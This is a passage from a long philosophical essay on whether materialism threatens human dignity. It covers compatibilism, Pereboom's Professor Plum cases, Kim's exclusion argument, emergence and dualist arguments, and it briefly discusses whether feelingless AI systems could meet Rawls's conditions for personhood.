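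A compatibilist can deny that the laws are fixed whatever Ruth does. David Lewis argued in 1981 that if someone in her position had acted differently, the laws would have been slightly different too, because a tiny event in her brain just before would have broken the actual laws. Her staying in bed wouldn't have *made* the laws different, so on this view she could have stayed in bed without having any power over physics. Van Inwagen thinks that if anybody is able to make a statement false, it isn't a law. He imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator that drives protons at twice the speed of light but decides that it would cost too much. In that case nothing ever travels faster than light, but this isn't a law, because the physicist could have made it false. Lewis could agree about the accelerator, since running it would itself violate the supposed law, but staying in bed wouldn't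 violate any law. The repaired logic can't settle the disagreement, because it is about a premise.

Some compatibilists have also argued that freedom needs determinism, because if a person's arm rose for no reason, that would no more be the person's doing than a twitch would. Van Inwagen answers that an event can be undetermined without being uncaused. His answer matters to materialists because they needn't be determinists, since some physical events may be random.

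### One act, two explanations

Even without determinism, physical explanation can seem to leave no room for acting on reasons. In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander distinguishes determinism, which is about how events come about, from mechanism, which is about how they can be explained. According to mechanism, every event has an explanation that doesn't mention purposes, intentions or desires. If a complete account of Ruth's movements mentions only nerve impulses and muscles, there may seem to be nothing left for her promise to explain.

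Dennett took up this worry in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), which Watson also reprints. He imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both explanations collapse. It is tempting to conclude that a mechanical explanation always drives out an explanation by reasons. Strander sets out the argument that Dennett has to defeat:

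1. One can explain human movements mechanically.
2. A mechanical explanation rules out an explanation by beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. Treating someone as a moral being requires explaining her conduct in the second way.
4. Moral responsibility requires treating her as a moral being.
5. So we could in principle discard moral responsibility.

Dennett rejects line 2. One can predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents inside it, by studying its program, or by working out what a good move would be. He calls these the physical, design and intentional stances, and success with one doesn't show that the others are mistaken. A calculator's circuits force it to answer 108 when someone enters 18 times 6, but 108 is still the right answer. Similarly, nerve impulses move Ruth's legs out of bed, but she still has a good reason to get up.

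The lesion is different because it makes reasons irrelevant. The man would avoid the word whatever anybody offered him to say it. The physical causes of Ruth's act include the traces that making a promise left in her brain, and she would have acted differently if her neighbour had phoned at six to cancel. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that if new information can change what someone does, prior causes such as the state of his glands can't determine it. Dennett replies that giving somebody information is itself a cause, which moves the air, then the eardrum, and then has complicated effects in the brain.

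Dennett also considers a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett accepts that any finite mechanism, including a human being, must have some blind spots, but he infers only that people are imperfectly rational. Strander points out that this answers a critic who thinks a rational being must respond to *every* relevant consideration, whereas MacIntyre's definition requires a response only to *some* relevant consideration. The point about information is therefore the better reply to MacIntyre.

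Dennett's argument shows that a being governed by physical laws can act on reasons, but not that such a being has moral claims on others. He says it isn't wrong to dismantle a chess computer, even though the intentional stance works very well on it. Regarding something as a person is a further step, which he calls a choice that can't be proved right or wrong. This won't reassure anyone who thinks human worth shouldn't depend on other people's choices.

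### What makes an act Ruth's own

A. J. Ayer distinguished a kleptomaniac from an ordinary thief by saying that the kleptomaniac would steal even if he resolved not to. If both thefts have physical causes, the difference must lie in the kind of cause. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt located it in desires about desires. Ruth wants to sleep and wants to keep her promise, but she also wants to be moved by her desire to keep the promise, and she is. A drug addict who hates his craving but acts on it lacks this harmony. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires wins a "wanton", and he thought that only beings who do care are persons.

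Watson finds two problems with this. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have perfectly harmonious desires because the state instilled them. And a desire about a desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what Ruth really wants when her longing for sleep does not.

Frankfurt had also argued, in 1969, that responsibility doesn't require being able to do otherwise. Suppose the neighbour's son has secretly put a chip in Ruth's brain that will make her decide to get up if she shows any sign of deciding to stay in bed. She shows no such sign, and the chip does nothing. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she deserves as much credit as she would without the chip. Incompatibilists reply that either the sign guarantees what she will decide, in which case the story assumes determinism, or it doesn't, in which case she could still have decided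 otherwise.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on this case in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that Ruth is responsible if her act comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Through this process she must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and in at least one possible situation it must lead her to act on a good reason to do otherwise. Ruth would have stayed at home, for example, if her own child had fallen seriously ill. Determinism doesn't threaten this responsiveness, which concerns what the same process would do in different circumstances. But the second condition may be too weak. A man with a terrible fear of going outdoors might leave his house only if it were on fire. He would meet the condition, yet few people would blame him for missing a wedding.

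The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, based his account of responsibility on the feelings people have about how others treat them. Ruth's neighbour is grateful to her. He would have resented her if he thought she had ignored the alarm, but would have stopped on learning that she had fainted. Small children and people with severe mental disorders are partly exempt from such feelings, and others tend to take an "objective" attitude to them, thinking about how to manage or treat them. Strawson argued that determinism gives no reason to take this attitude to everybody, because it doesn't imply that everybody is incapable of ordinary relationships. He thought the practice of responding to people with such feelings, taken as a whole, "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside.

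An incompatibilist will answer that, by the practice's own standards of fairness, nobody deserves resentment for what they couldn't help. Watson imagines a member of a nudist club who keeps his clothes on at dinner and pleads determinism. The plea is ridiculous, but it would be less so if he had a phobia about undressing. Incompatibilists say the phobia excuses him because it shows that something outside his control caused his behaviour. Watson doubts this, since nobody knows whether phobias determine behaviour in any strict sense. The simpler explanation, which Fischer and Ravizza would give, is that a phobia stops people from acting on good reasons.

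### Professor Plum

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom designed a series of cases to show that none of these accounts is enough. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He endorses the desire that moves him, he isn't acting out of character, and he would have responded to some reasons not to kill her.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking about what to do, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her.
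2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads inevitably to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either, and that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. Pereboom also doubts that randomness would help, so he thinks people probably lack this kind of responsibility even if determinism is false.

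Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza can say that in case 1 the process that leads to the killing isn't Plum's own. Dennett anticipated this sort of reply in 1973 with the example of Tom, in whom somebody has implanted the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is otherwise rational, he will drop the belief as soon as somebody asks for the brother's name and he can't give one. If he clings to it against all the evidence, the implant has damaged his rationality and he isn't responsible for acting on it. But Dennett also thought that a manipulator makes no difference in itself, since a brain haemorrhage could have the same effect. This helps Pereboom, who can likewise replace his neuroscientists with an accident. He can also stipulate that Plum reasons as well as most murderers do.

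Michael McKenna, another compatibilist, reasons from case 4 back to case 1. He thinks it is at least an open question whether the ordinary Plum of case 4 is responsible. If no difference between the cases matters, it should be an open question in case 1 as well. This avoids a contradiction, but many people find it obvious that a man isn't to blame for a decision that somebody else produced by pressing a button. Pereboom's argument probably weakens the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer simply because of what they did.

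The four-case argument does not weaken the claim that Plum matters morally. The neuroscientists in the first two cases wrong him by taking over his mind, and torturing him for fun would be wrong in all four. If a lack of ultimate control over one's character removed moral status, nobody could object to the manipulation on Plum's behalf.

### Being owed something without being free

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible. A moral patient is any being with moral status. Ruth is both. A newborn baby can't keep or break a promise, and a dog that bites a child isn't guilty of anything, but anyone who hurts the baby or the dog for amusement wrongs it. So a being can have moral status without the kind of freedom philosophers dispute. Even if determinism meant that adults were only moral patients, it would still be wrong to hurt them.

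A Kantian may reply that dignity is more than a claim not to suffer, and that only autonomous beings have it. But then newborns lack dignity too, unless the potential for autonomy is enough to confer it. Rawls, whose account of citizenship Howells-Whitaker and Lazar adopt, relied on children's capacity to develop moral powers and postponed the question of people who will never develop them. Christine Korsgaard, also working from Kant, argues that people should treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

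Some of what people owe one another depends on a kind of freedom. A surgeon needs Ruth's consent because she can understand the operation and decide for herself. He checks whether she grasps the risks and can weigh them, but he doesn't need to know whether her neurons obey deterministic laws. The freedom that makes her consent important seems to be the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, and Pereboom's argument is compatible with her having it.

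Basing *worth* on this freedom would be riskier. Badger, a materialist, holds that people are responsible to the extent that the frontal cortex lets them control their impulses, and notes that head injuries, neglect and lead pollution can all reduce this control. If dignity varied with impulse control, a child exposed to lead might have less of it. Badger also reports Isaiah Berlin's fear that equating freedom with reason would lead some people to treat the less rational as lesser beings.

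Free-will sceptics mostly deny that their view lowers human worth. Pereboom rejects what he calls basic desert, the idea that someone can deserve blame or punishment just for having knowingly done wrong. He still thinks acts can be wrong and people can love one another and live meaningful lives. He compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a serious disease. He argues that society may confine them to protect others, but must treat them decently and not make them suffer more than that protection requires. Gregg Caruso has developed this comparison into a detailed proposal for criminal justice. Both writers would give offenders stronger protection than people who think criminals deserve to suffer would.

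Saul Smilansky is gloomier. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he agrees that nobody has ultimate control over what they are, but he fears that people who fully absorbed this would find it harder to respect themselves and others for their achievements. He thinks it is fortunate that most people don't. Even if he is right, this threatens the worth that people earn, which is much like the credit that Skinner called dignity. Ruth may have less reason to be proud of getting up at six, but her neighbour still has no right to steal her car.

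### Persons without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Kant and Rawls in basing the highest moral status on what a being can do. They use Rawls's account of citizenship, on which a full and equal member of society needs two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think current systems have both powers.

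Acting from justice, rather than merely in line with it, seems to need an inner motive. They answer that Rawls wanted to exclude people who obey fair rules only while it suits them. What matters is whether the commitment would survive if cheating were to one's advantage, and one can test this more thoroughly in a machine than in a human being. The second power is the capacity for a conception of the good, which needn't refer to feelings. An artist, for example, might devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy.

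One might object that an AI system's values come from its training, so they are not its own. Its situation resembles Pereboom's second case, in which neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that upbringing shapes human values too, and that what matters is being able to revise them. Rawls called citizens free because they can change their ideas of the good, make claims in their own name and take responsibility for their aims. None of these abilities obviously requires an exemption from physical law.

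Their case against adding sentience as a further condition is less convincing. They imagine a system that has both powers but no feelings, and then gains as much sentience as a shrimp. They say it would be absurd for so small a change to turn something with the status of a chair into a full citizen. But a small addition can complete a set of conditions, as the last signature does on a contract. They also ask what felt understanding would contribute to fair cooperation that the same behaviour without feeling would not. It may contribute nothing, but a defender of sentience can still say that sentience determines whether there is anybody there to wrong, as Chalmers's preference for saving one conscious human over five zombies suggests.

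Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that such systems would be persons if they came to exist, but that people would have to rethink what they and the systems owed one another. For example, it is unclear how many votes to give a citizen who can copy itself at will.

Anyone who says that no physical system can have dignity must either reject this view or explain which of the two powers a physical system can't have. Ruth keeps her promises and decides how to live, and the evidence for this is the same whether or not she has a soul. A reader who thinks the powers aren't enough without feeling can add that Ruth has feelings too. The critic can still reject the view by saying that real dignity needs something more, such as a soul. Rawls's approach doesn't refute this, because it excludes contested doctrines about the soul only from decisions about who counts as a citizen, whether or not those doctrines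 are true.

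## Whether emergent properties restore a difference that matters

A critic who thinks that dignity requires more than Rawls's two powers can appeal to emergence instead of a soul. Emergentists hold that human beings consist entirely of matter, but that matter organised in certain ways has properties its parts lack. If consciousness or free choice is such a property, the difference between people and machines might be deeper than a difference in arrangement. Whether a materialist can agree depends on the kind of emergence involved.

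### Traffic jams and new forces

A traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The positions of the cars and the reactions of the drivers fix everything the jam does, so explaining it requires no special law of jams. Philosophers call this weak emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergent things, such as tornadoes, as dependent on their parts but also partly autonomous. A tornado cannot exist without its dust and air, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes without knowing any particle physics. Materialists can accept weak emergence, and Dennett's soul made of tiny robots would be an example of it.

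Strong emergence requires new causal powers that the physics of the parts does not determine. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its most developed early form in 1925, arguing that some properties of a whole could not be deduced, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other combinations. If Ruth's thoughts were strongly emergent, someone who knew the state of every particle in her brain, and all the laws that hold in rocks and gases, would still sometimes wrongly predict what her hands would do next, which a materialist has to deny.

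Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that only two forms of emergence, weak and strong, can do justice to the phenomena people call emergent. She thinks some cases of consciousness and free will are weakly emergent, and argues that some free will is strongly emergent. The labels can mislead, since Jaegwon Kim, in *Making Sense of Emergence*, classed emergentism in general as "nonreductive materialism".

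Weak emergence distinguishes a woman from her atoms sorted into jars, but not from every machine. A chess program's strategy depends on its circuits much as her plans depend on her neurons. So anyone who wants to use emergence to set people apart from all machines will be drawn to strong emergence.

### A thinking organism or a new soul

O'Connor and Jacobs (2010), in *Emergent Individuals and the Resurrection*, agree with materialists that a person is a living organism but deny that her conscious states are physical. Thoughts and pains seem to them fundamentally unlike any pattern of firing neurons, however complicated. On their view, the brain causes and sustains these states, which then help determine what the brain does. All the features of an ordinary composite object, such as a table, consist in the features and relations of its parts, so a complete account of how the world unfolds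 could mention only the parts. Such an account would also have to mention the person, because her conscious states affect what happens and do not consist in the features and relations of her parts.

O'Connor and Jacobs deny that this is belief in a soul under another name, because Ruth's mental states have no workings that anyone could describe apart from her brain. On their view, mental and physical states jointly produce whatever comes next, and "there is but one unity here, not two". The distinction seems fair, but they assume, without arguing for it at length, that thinking organisms have strongly emergent properties. Their main reason is that conscious states seem so unlike brain states, and Kammerer has given materialists grounds for distrusting how conscious states seem.

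William Hasker, another American philosopher, thinks that new properties aren't enough and that the brain must give rise to a new thing that has them. Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy, reports his analogy with a magnet, which generates a field that is quite unlike the metal and acts back on it. He set out his main reason in a lecture, *The Dialectic of Soul and Body* (2013). It goes roughly like this:

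1. When Ruth watches her neighbour's face and hears his voice, a single subject is aware of both.
2. No single neuron is aware of the whole scene.
3. Ruth's awareness can't exist in pieces, with one piece in each neuron, because something must be aware of the whole.
4. So the subject is not the brain but something without parts, a soul that emerges from the brain.

A materialist will say that the whole brain, or the whole woman, is aware of the scene even though no neuron is, just as a cow is alive although none of its atoms is. Hasker can answer that biologists know how the activities of cells make up a life, whereas nobody knows how they make up a single point of view. He is right about this gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that physicalists have no worked-out account of the unity of experience. It adds that this unity seems weaker in "split-brain" patients, in whom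 surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. This is roughly what one would expect if unity depends on how the parts communicate, and it is harder to explain if the subject has no parts to separate. Hasker could still say that a damaged brain generates its soul imperfectly, or generates two.

Stewart Goetz, who commented on the lecture and believes in souls, was uneasy for another reason. He thought creating a new substance out of nothing was a remarkable power to attribute to matter.

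Hasker also considered the worry that his view concedes too much to materialists to support human dignity. He replied that he can still use all the usual arguments against materialism, including the argument from the unity of consciousness. But he thinks that dogs have unified consciousness too, and asks who "that has loved and been loved by a dog" could doubt that dogs have ideas of particular individuals. By his own reasoning, a dog has an emergent soul, so having one can't explain why people would matter more than dogs. Hasker would need to appeal to what human souls can do, such as reason.

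### A hand in ice water

Strong emergentists often claim that their view is needed to explain how minds affect bodies at all. Kim's exclusion argument makes the problem vivid, though Kim himself drew a different moral from it. Suppose Ruth volunteers for an experiment on pain and keeps her hand in a bucket of ice water until it hurts too much, then pulls it out. (Snatching a hand from a flame would be a poor example, because that reflex starts in the spinal cord before the person feels anything.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Kim's premises in general terms, and in Ruth's case they are these:

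1. Dependence: Ruth's pain occurs only because some underlying brain state occurs, and that brain state guarantees the pain.
2. Reality: the pain is real.
3. Efficacy: the pain causes her hand to move.
4. Distinctness: the pain is not identical to the brain state.
5. Closure: every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

Premise 5 implies that the movement of Ruth's hand has a purely physical cause, and the obvious candidate is the brain state beneath the pain. Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that the pain is a second cause of the same movement. The movement is then like the breaking of a window that two stones hit at the same instant, each hard enough to break it alone. Such coincidences happen occasionally, but Kim thought it absurd that one should happen every time anybody acts because of a pain, a belief or a wish.

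The argument applies to mental effects as well as bodily movement. If the pain makes Ruth afraid, her fear also has a basis in her brain, and the earlier brain state produces that basis. So the earlier brain state seems to be enough to produce the fear, which again leaves nothing for the pain to cause.

The four premises cannot all be true, and the main theories of mind differ over which to reject. Eliminativists about pain reject premise 2. Epiphenomenalists, who think that mental states have no effects, reject premise 3. Substance dualists usually reject premise 1. Kim recommended rejecting premise 4 and saying that the pain is the brain state, so that the hand's movement has one cause with two names. His argument is therefore a problem for materialists who say that pain consists in a brain state without being identical to it, but not for those who identify the two. Many materialists deny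 the identity because they think an octopus with a very different brain could also be in pain.

### Making a difference

Materialists of this sort can reply that Kim has the wrong idea of a cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, borrow an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson square and pecks. The square's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be misleading to call that the cause. The pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet square just as readily, so the square's being red made the difference.

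List and Menzies turn this into a test. One property makes a difference to another if, across all relevantly similar situations, the second is present whenever the first is present and absent whenever the first is absent. Ruth's pain could pass this test, because in similar situations she pulls her hand out whenever it hurts that much and leaves it in whenever it doesn't. The exact pattern of firing in her brain fails, because if a few neurons had fired a moment later, she would still have been in the same pain and done the same thing. In this case the pain excludes the detailed brain state as a cause, which reverses Kim's result.

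List and Menzies also describe experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in monkeys' brains as the monkeys reached for one of eight targets. A computer program used average firing rates to predict the correct target 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so a monkey's intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit can take many forms at the level of single neurons. If any of those forms would have led to the same reach, the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the particular firing pattern. But in some cases the details matter and both levels make a difference, so List and Menzies conclude that whether one cause excludes another varies from case to case.

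In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their theory and doubts that they have shown Kim's principle to be false even for causes of this kind. Beebee is "pretty confident" that some defence of mental causation along these lines succeeds, and thinks James Woodward's version is the most likely to.

Kim could reply that he was asking what *produces* the movement. Nerve impulses make the muscles contract, and the pigeon example doesn't show that pain adds any force of its own. This is correct, but a materialist shouldn't want pain to add force. She wants it to be true that Ruth moved her hand because it hurt, and the difference-making test gives a good sense in which it is. By the same test, a chess program moved its queen because the queen was under attack, so the test preserves mental causes but doesn't make people any less like machines.

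Even if every reply to Kim failed, pain could still matter. Piotr's nightly hour of agony seems terrible even though it never causes him to move. Rational agency would be harder to defend, because a promise that played no part in getting Ruth out of bed could hardly be her reason for getting up.

### Looking for a new force

Strong emergentists usually reject closure. They think that Ruth's pain has a power of its own, which helps move her hand and which no purely physical cause supplies. Such a power would break no known law of physics. Physicists use the basic equations of quantum mechanics to work out how a system will change, but they must first put in the forces or energies at work, and the equations don't include a complete list of these. Brian McLaughlin, a critic of strong emergence, grants that a force found only in brains would be no more problematic in this respect than the familiar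 forces.

Physicists have added basic forces when the evidence required it, as with the weak nuclear force. Similar evidence for strong emergence would be a neuron that fired, or failed to fire, when all the known electrical and chemical influences on it should have had the opposite effect. The anomaly would have to occur regularly, and only when neurons were organised in certain ways, for instance in conscious brains but not in anaesthetised ones. McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for anything of the kind. A small effect might have escaped notice, because nobody can calculate from physics what an entire brain should do, but that possibility is only a reason to keep looking.

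The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several proposed cases of strong emergence, including quantum entanglement, in which two particles that have interacted show correlations that separate descriptions of each can't explain. The separate states of the parts don't fix the state of the whole, which should make everyone less sure that wholes must always work the way materialists once expected. But the correlations concern features the particles already had, such as spin, and involve no new kind of power. They also occur in physics itself, so they give people nothing that the rest of nature lacks.

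Chemistry is more disputed. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, contain exactly the same atoms in different structures. Robin Hendry argues that the quantum mechanics of a molecule's particles may not fix which structure it has. Eric Scerri answers that the molecule's interaction with its surroundings might fix it. The question remains open, but history slightly favours Scerri's side, since emergentism lost most of its followers soon after Broad wrote, when quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds.

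When people choose, it often seems to them that they, rather than the influences on them, settle what they do. O'Connor treats this experience as evidence for a strongly emergent power of choice. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet thought he had evidence against conscious control. When he asked people to move whenever they chose, a build-up of brain activity began before the moment they reported deciding. Critics point out that people are bad at timing their own decisions, and research since 2012 has raised doubts about whether the build-up plays any part in producing the movement. Libet's findings therefore don't refute O'Connor. But the feeling of choosing freely is weak evidence for a new power in nature, because it is hard to see how choosing would feel any different if ordinary neural activity produced the choice.

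Some philosophers accept strongly emergent feelings and keep causal closure by denying that these feelings cause anything. No brain scan could count against this view. But it implies that Ruth's pain plays no part in causing her to believe or say that she is in pain.

### Persons, flags and dollar bills

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker looked for a difference between people and the rest of nature that didn't depend on a gap in physics. In *Our Place in Nature*, she holds that a person is "wholly material" but not identical to her body. Her body constitutes her, as a piece of cloth constitutes a flag. The cloth existed before it was a flag, so the two can't be the same thing, yet the flag isn't the cloth plus something else. In the same way, paper constitutes a dollar bill in the right legal circumstances, and a hydrogen atom and a chlorine atom constitute a molecule of hydrogen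 chloride when they bond.

According to Baker, a person is something with a first-person perspective, which in its full form is the ability to think of oneself *as* oneself. A woman with amnesia might read that Lynne Baker is dying and feel sorry for her, without realising that she is Lynne Baker. She could still wonder how she herself will die, without needing a name or description to think of herself. Baker thinks that no set of third-person facts captures this thought. Infants have a simpler form of the perspective, which involves feeling, having states directed at things, and imitating. Some animals may have this too, but Baker denies that they are persons, because only human infants can develop the full form.

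Baker's argument that persons are more than animals is less persuasive than the picture. She says that self-consciousness is unique to us, so if it were just a property of human animals, there would be a gap in the animal kingdom. Since biologists find no such gap, she concludes that it isn't. But biologists deny a gap in genes, anatomy and bodily functions, whereas self-consciousness creates one in what a creature can think. One species could easily have a unique mental ability without any break in the family tree. Baker herself says that small biological differences can have big effects.

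In *Selfless Persons* (2015), Baker responded to Mark Johnston's claim that there can be goodness in a wholly impersonal world. Johnston had argued that no lasting self exists to justify people's special concern for their own future, and that a good person gives everybody's interests the same weight as her own. Baker agreed that there are no selves of the sort Johnston had in mind, but replied that nobody can give others' interests the same weight as her own unless she can think of some interests *as* her own. On her view, a description of the world without first-person facts would be "ontologically incomplete" and would omit what Johnston's good person needs in order to be good.

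This is a good point about moral agents, but it doesn't cover everything good or bad. A scalded dog's pain is bad even if the dog never thinks of itself as a subject. The point also doesn't clearly count against materialism. When the woman with amnesia realises "I am Lynne Baker", she gains a thought that she couldn't have had in other words, and it will change what she does. A materialist can say that this is a new way of thinking about a person she had already read about. Similarly, adding a "you are here" arrow to a map makes it more useful to a lost walker without adding a place to the landscape.

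### Which novelty matters

A property can be emergent without giving moral status to the thing that has it. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. No single electron has this property, called superconductivity, and physicists took nearly half a century to explain it. Nobody wrongs a superconducting wire by letting it warm up, and this would still be true if the explanation had failed and superconductivity had turned out to be strongly emergent. Similarly, livers would not acquire rights if physiologists discovered a wholly new force at work in them.

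So the emergentist has to say which emergent property gives people moral status, and that property then explains the status. Baker seems to have seen this. She calls persons "morally and ontologically special", but her examples of new kinds of thing include dollar bills, and in a reply to a critic she denied that whatever is important to us must mark a basic kind of being. When she explains why persons are morally special, she says that a first-person perspective lets them examine their goals, own up to what they have done, and worry about their futures. Reichlin, in *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, likewise thinks that this perspective helps make persons' lives "peculiarly valuable and important".

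Reductive materialists also think that people have these abilities, and disagree with O'Connor, Hasker and Baker only about what they ultimately are. If physicists proved that no new force operates in the brain, it would be bizarre to conclude that torture victims no longer had a complaint against their torturers.

An emergentist can fairly reply that materialists keep using words such as "pain" but leave out what those words refer to. Perhaps pain has the importance everybody gives it only if it is something over and above the firing of neurons. Pautz's argument gives some support to this view, and it may be right. But then pain matters because of how it feels, and the emergentist still needs an argument that nothing physical could feel that way, since calling the feeling emergent doesn't show this.

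Strong emergence would not reserve moral status for human beings either. If new powers appear whenever matter has the right organisation, they could appear in a machine with that organisation. Baker accepts something close to this. She thinks that a thing's nature depends more on what it can do than on what it is made of, as with clocks, and that a person could come to have a bionic body. Someone who wants to exclude all machines would have to add that only living tissue can support the relevant property, a claim that Seth and other biological naturalists have had trouble establishing.

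The emergentist has most to gain in the case of free choice. If Professor Plum had a strongly emergent power to choose, his upbringing and neurons might not determine whether he killed Ms White, and he might deserve blame in the sense that Pereboom thinks nobody does. Emergence alone would not be enough for this, because the new power could itself follow deterministic laws.

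## Whether an immaterial soul would secure human worth

Dualists think that something about people is immaterial. Some say it is a soul, and others say it is only the felt side of experience. If either group is right, the first premise of the argument from materialism is false, because persons are more than matter under physical law. That alone wouldn't show that persons have worth. Someone who says that people have worth because they have souls still has to explain how a soul gives them worth.

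### Souls, forms and feelings

Descartes could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking. In the *Meditations* (1641), he argued that he could clearly conceive of his mind existing without his body, that God could make real whatever he clearly conceived, and that mind and body must therefore be two things. He held that only the mind thinks and only the body takes up space. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that someone can be certain that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, although the theorem must hold for every right-angled triangle.

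The British philosopher Richard Swinburne gives a more careful argument. He thinks it is logically possible that he will go on existing even if his entire body is destroyed. But, he argues, nothing can go on existing unless some part of it does, so he must already have a part that isn't bodily, which is his soul. Materialists usually reply that he has shown only that he can imagine surviving. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible.

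Hylomorphists think Descartes was wrong to treat the soul as a second thing alongside the body. In Aristotle's alternative, which Kraynak explains in his essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, a soul is whatever makes a body alive and able to move and function as a whole, so every living thing has one. A plant's soul consists of powers such as feeding, growing and reproducing. An animal's soul also includes perception, and a human being's also includes thought.

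Thomas Aquinas adapted this view to Christianity in the thirteenth century. He argued that understanding a universal idea, such as what all triangles have in common, can't be done by any bodily organ, and concluded that the human soul can outlast the body. But he didn't think a surviving soul was a complete person. Lee and George (2009), in *Human Beings Are Persons*, also hold that human beings are animals, which begin and cease to exist with the human organism. They reject the idea that the body is merely a tool a person uses.

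Hylomorphism can come close to materialism. Searle calls the mind a feature of the brain in roughly the way that solidity is a feature of a table, and Kraynak thinks he has rediscovered Aristotle's rational soul. If so, Dennett could believe in rational souls too, because a materialist can accept a feature like solidity, which the arrangement of the table's molecules explains. Aquinas differs from Dennett in claiming that thought needs no organ.

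Property dualists don't posit souls. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that we can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. He concluded that such a world is possible, and that the physical facts therefore don't determine who is conscious. He thinks extra laws of nature link experience to the way a physical system is organised. On this view, a silicon copy of a brain with the same organisation would have the same experiences, so a machine could have any non-physical properties that Chalmers's dualism attributes to people.

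A more radical alternative treats matter as an appearance. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, compare reality to an ocean of experience, in which lifeless objects are ripples and each living body is a whirlpool that keeps itself going. They call this view biological idealism and regard a self-maintaining body as the necessary outward sign of a conscious subject. They use "consciousness" for undergoing the process of life, a kind of experience they consider deeper than the way things feel. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic, for example, undergoes the loss but feels nothing.

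Bekkers and Ciaunica imagine that an AI begging for its life and a silent pre-term baby of 36 weeks depend on a power supply that can sustain only one of them. They would unplug the AI. Most materialists would also choose the baby, if only because it is much more likely to feel pain. The choice is harder to explain by the deeper kind of experience, because a bacterium also keeps itself going and so undergoes life as the baby does. If babies matter more than bacteria, something else must explain why, and the obvious candidates are the baby's feelings and the life it could lead.

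### The argument from worth

Some dualists think that human worth is itself evidence against materialism. J. P. Moreland, an American Christian philosopher who believes in souls, lists equal human worth among the facts that he thinks a naturalist can't explain. The simplest version of the argument has two premises:

1. Persons have intrinsic moral worth.
2. Nothing merely physical has intrinsic moral worth.
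3. So persons are not merely physical.

The argument is valid because a merely physical person would have intrinsic worth by line 1 and lack it by line 2, which is a contradiction.

Most materialists accept line 1, so the argument depends on line 2, the claim that nothing merely physical has worth. Someone who thinks that human beings are worthless also relies on this claim, reasoning that persons are merely physical and therefore have no worth. If a dualist persuades people of line 2 but can't persuade them that souls exist, she will have given them a reason to think that nobody matters.

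Stones and toasters are poor evidence that merely physical things have no worth, because their lack of feelings could explain why they have none. Dogs do have worth, so they are evidence against the claim if they are merely physical. Swinburne and Moreland can answer that many animals have souls, but then having a soul doesn't distinguish people from those animals.

Lee and George offer a better reason. They write that if human beings differed only in degree from other animals, plants and molecules, it would be "hard to see any justification" for treating humans with full moral respect, for example as ends and never merely as means. They connect this with the idea that all animals are by-products of the blind shuffling of simpler things.

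Two things can differ in kind even if both are physical. A key either opens a lock or doesn't, even though a locksmith can turn one kind of key into the other by filing away a little metal. Similarly, a materialist can say that a molecule has no ability at all to keep a promise, without mentioning souls. Whether human beings arose from a blind process doesn't seem to matter much to their worth either. It would be wrong for parents to treat a child they conceived by accident worse than one they planned.

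Nor would a difference in kind be enough. Gases differ in kind from crystals, and neither has any worth. Line 2 is a claim about everything that matter could ever do, including feel and love, so it needs much stronger support than the observation that human worth is hard to explain. (Pautz's significance argument is more modest, because it concerns only conscious awareness and starts from particular reasons for thinking that no physical relation could be equally important.)

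### Infants, and people who will never reason

The best argument for a human soul or nature is that it could explain why people have equal worth. Adults differ in how well they reason, newborns can't reason yet, and some people with severe brain damage never will. If worth depends on such abilities, it is hard to see how all these people could have it equally.

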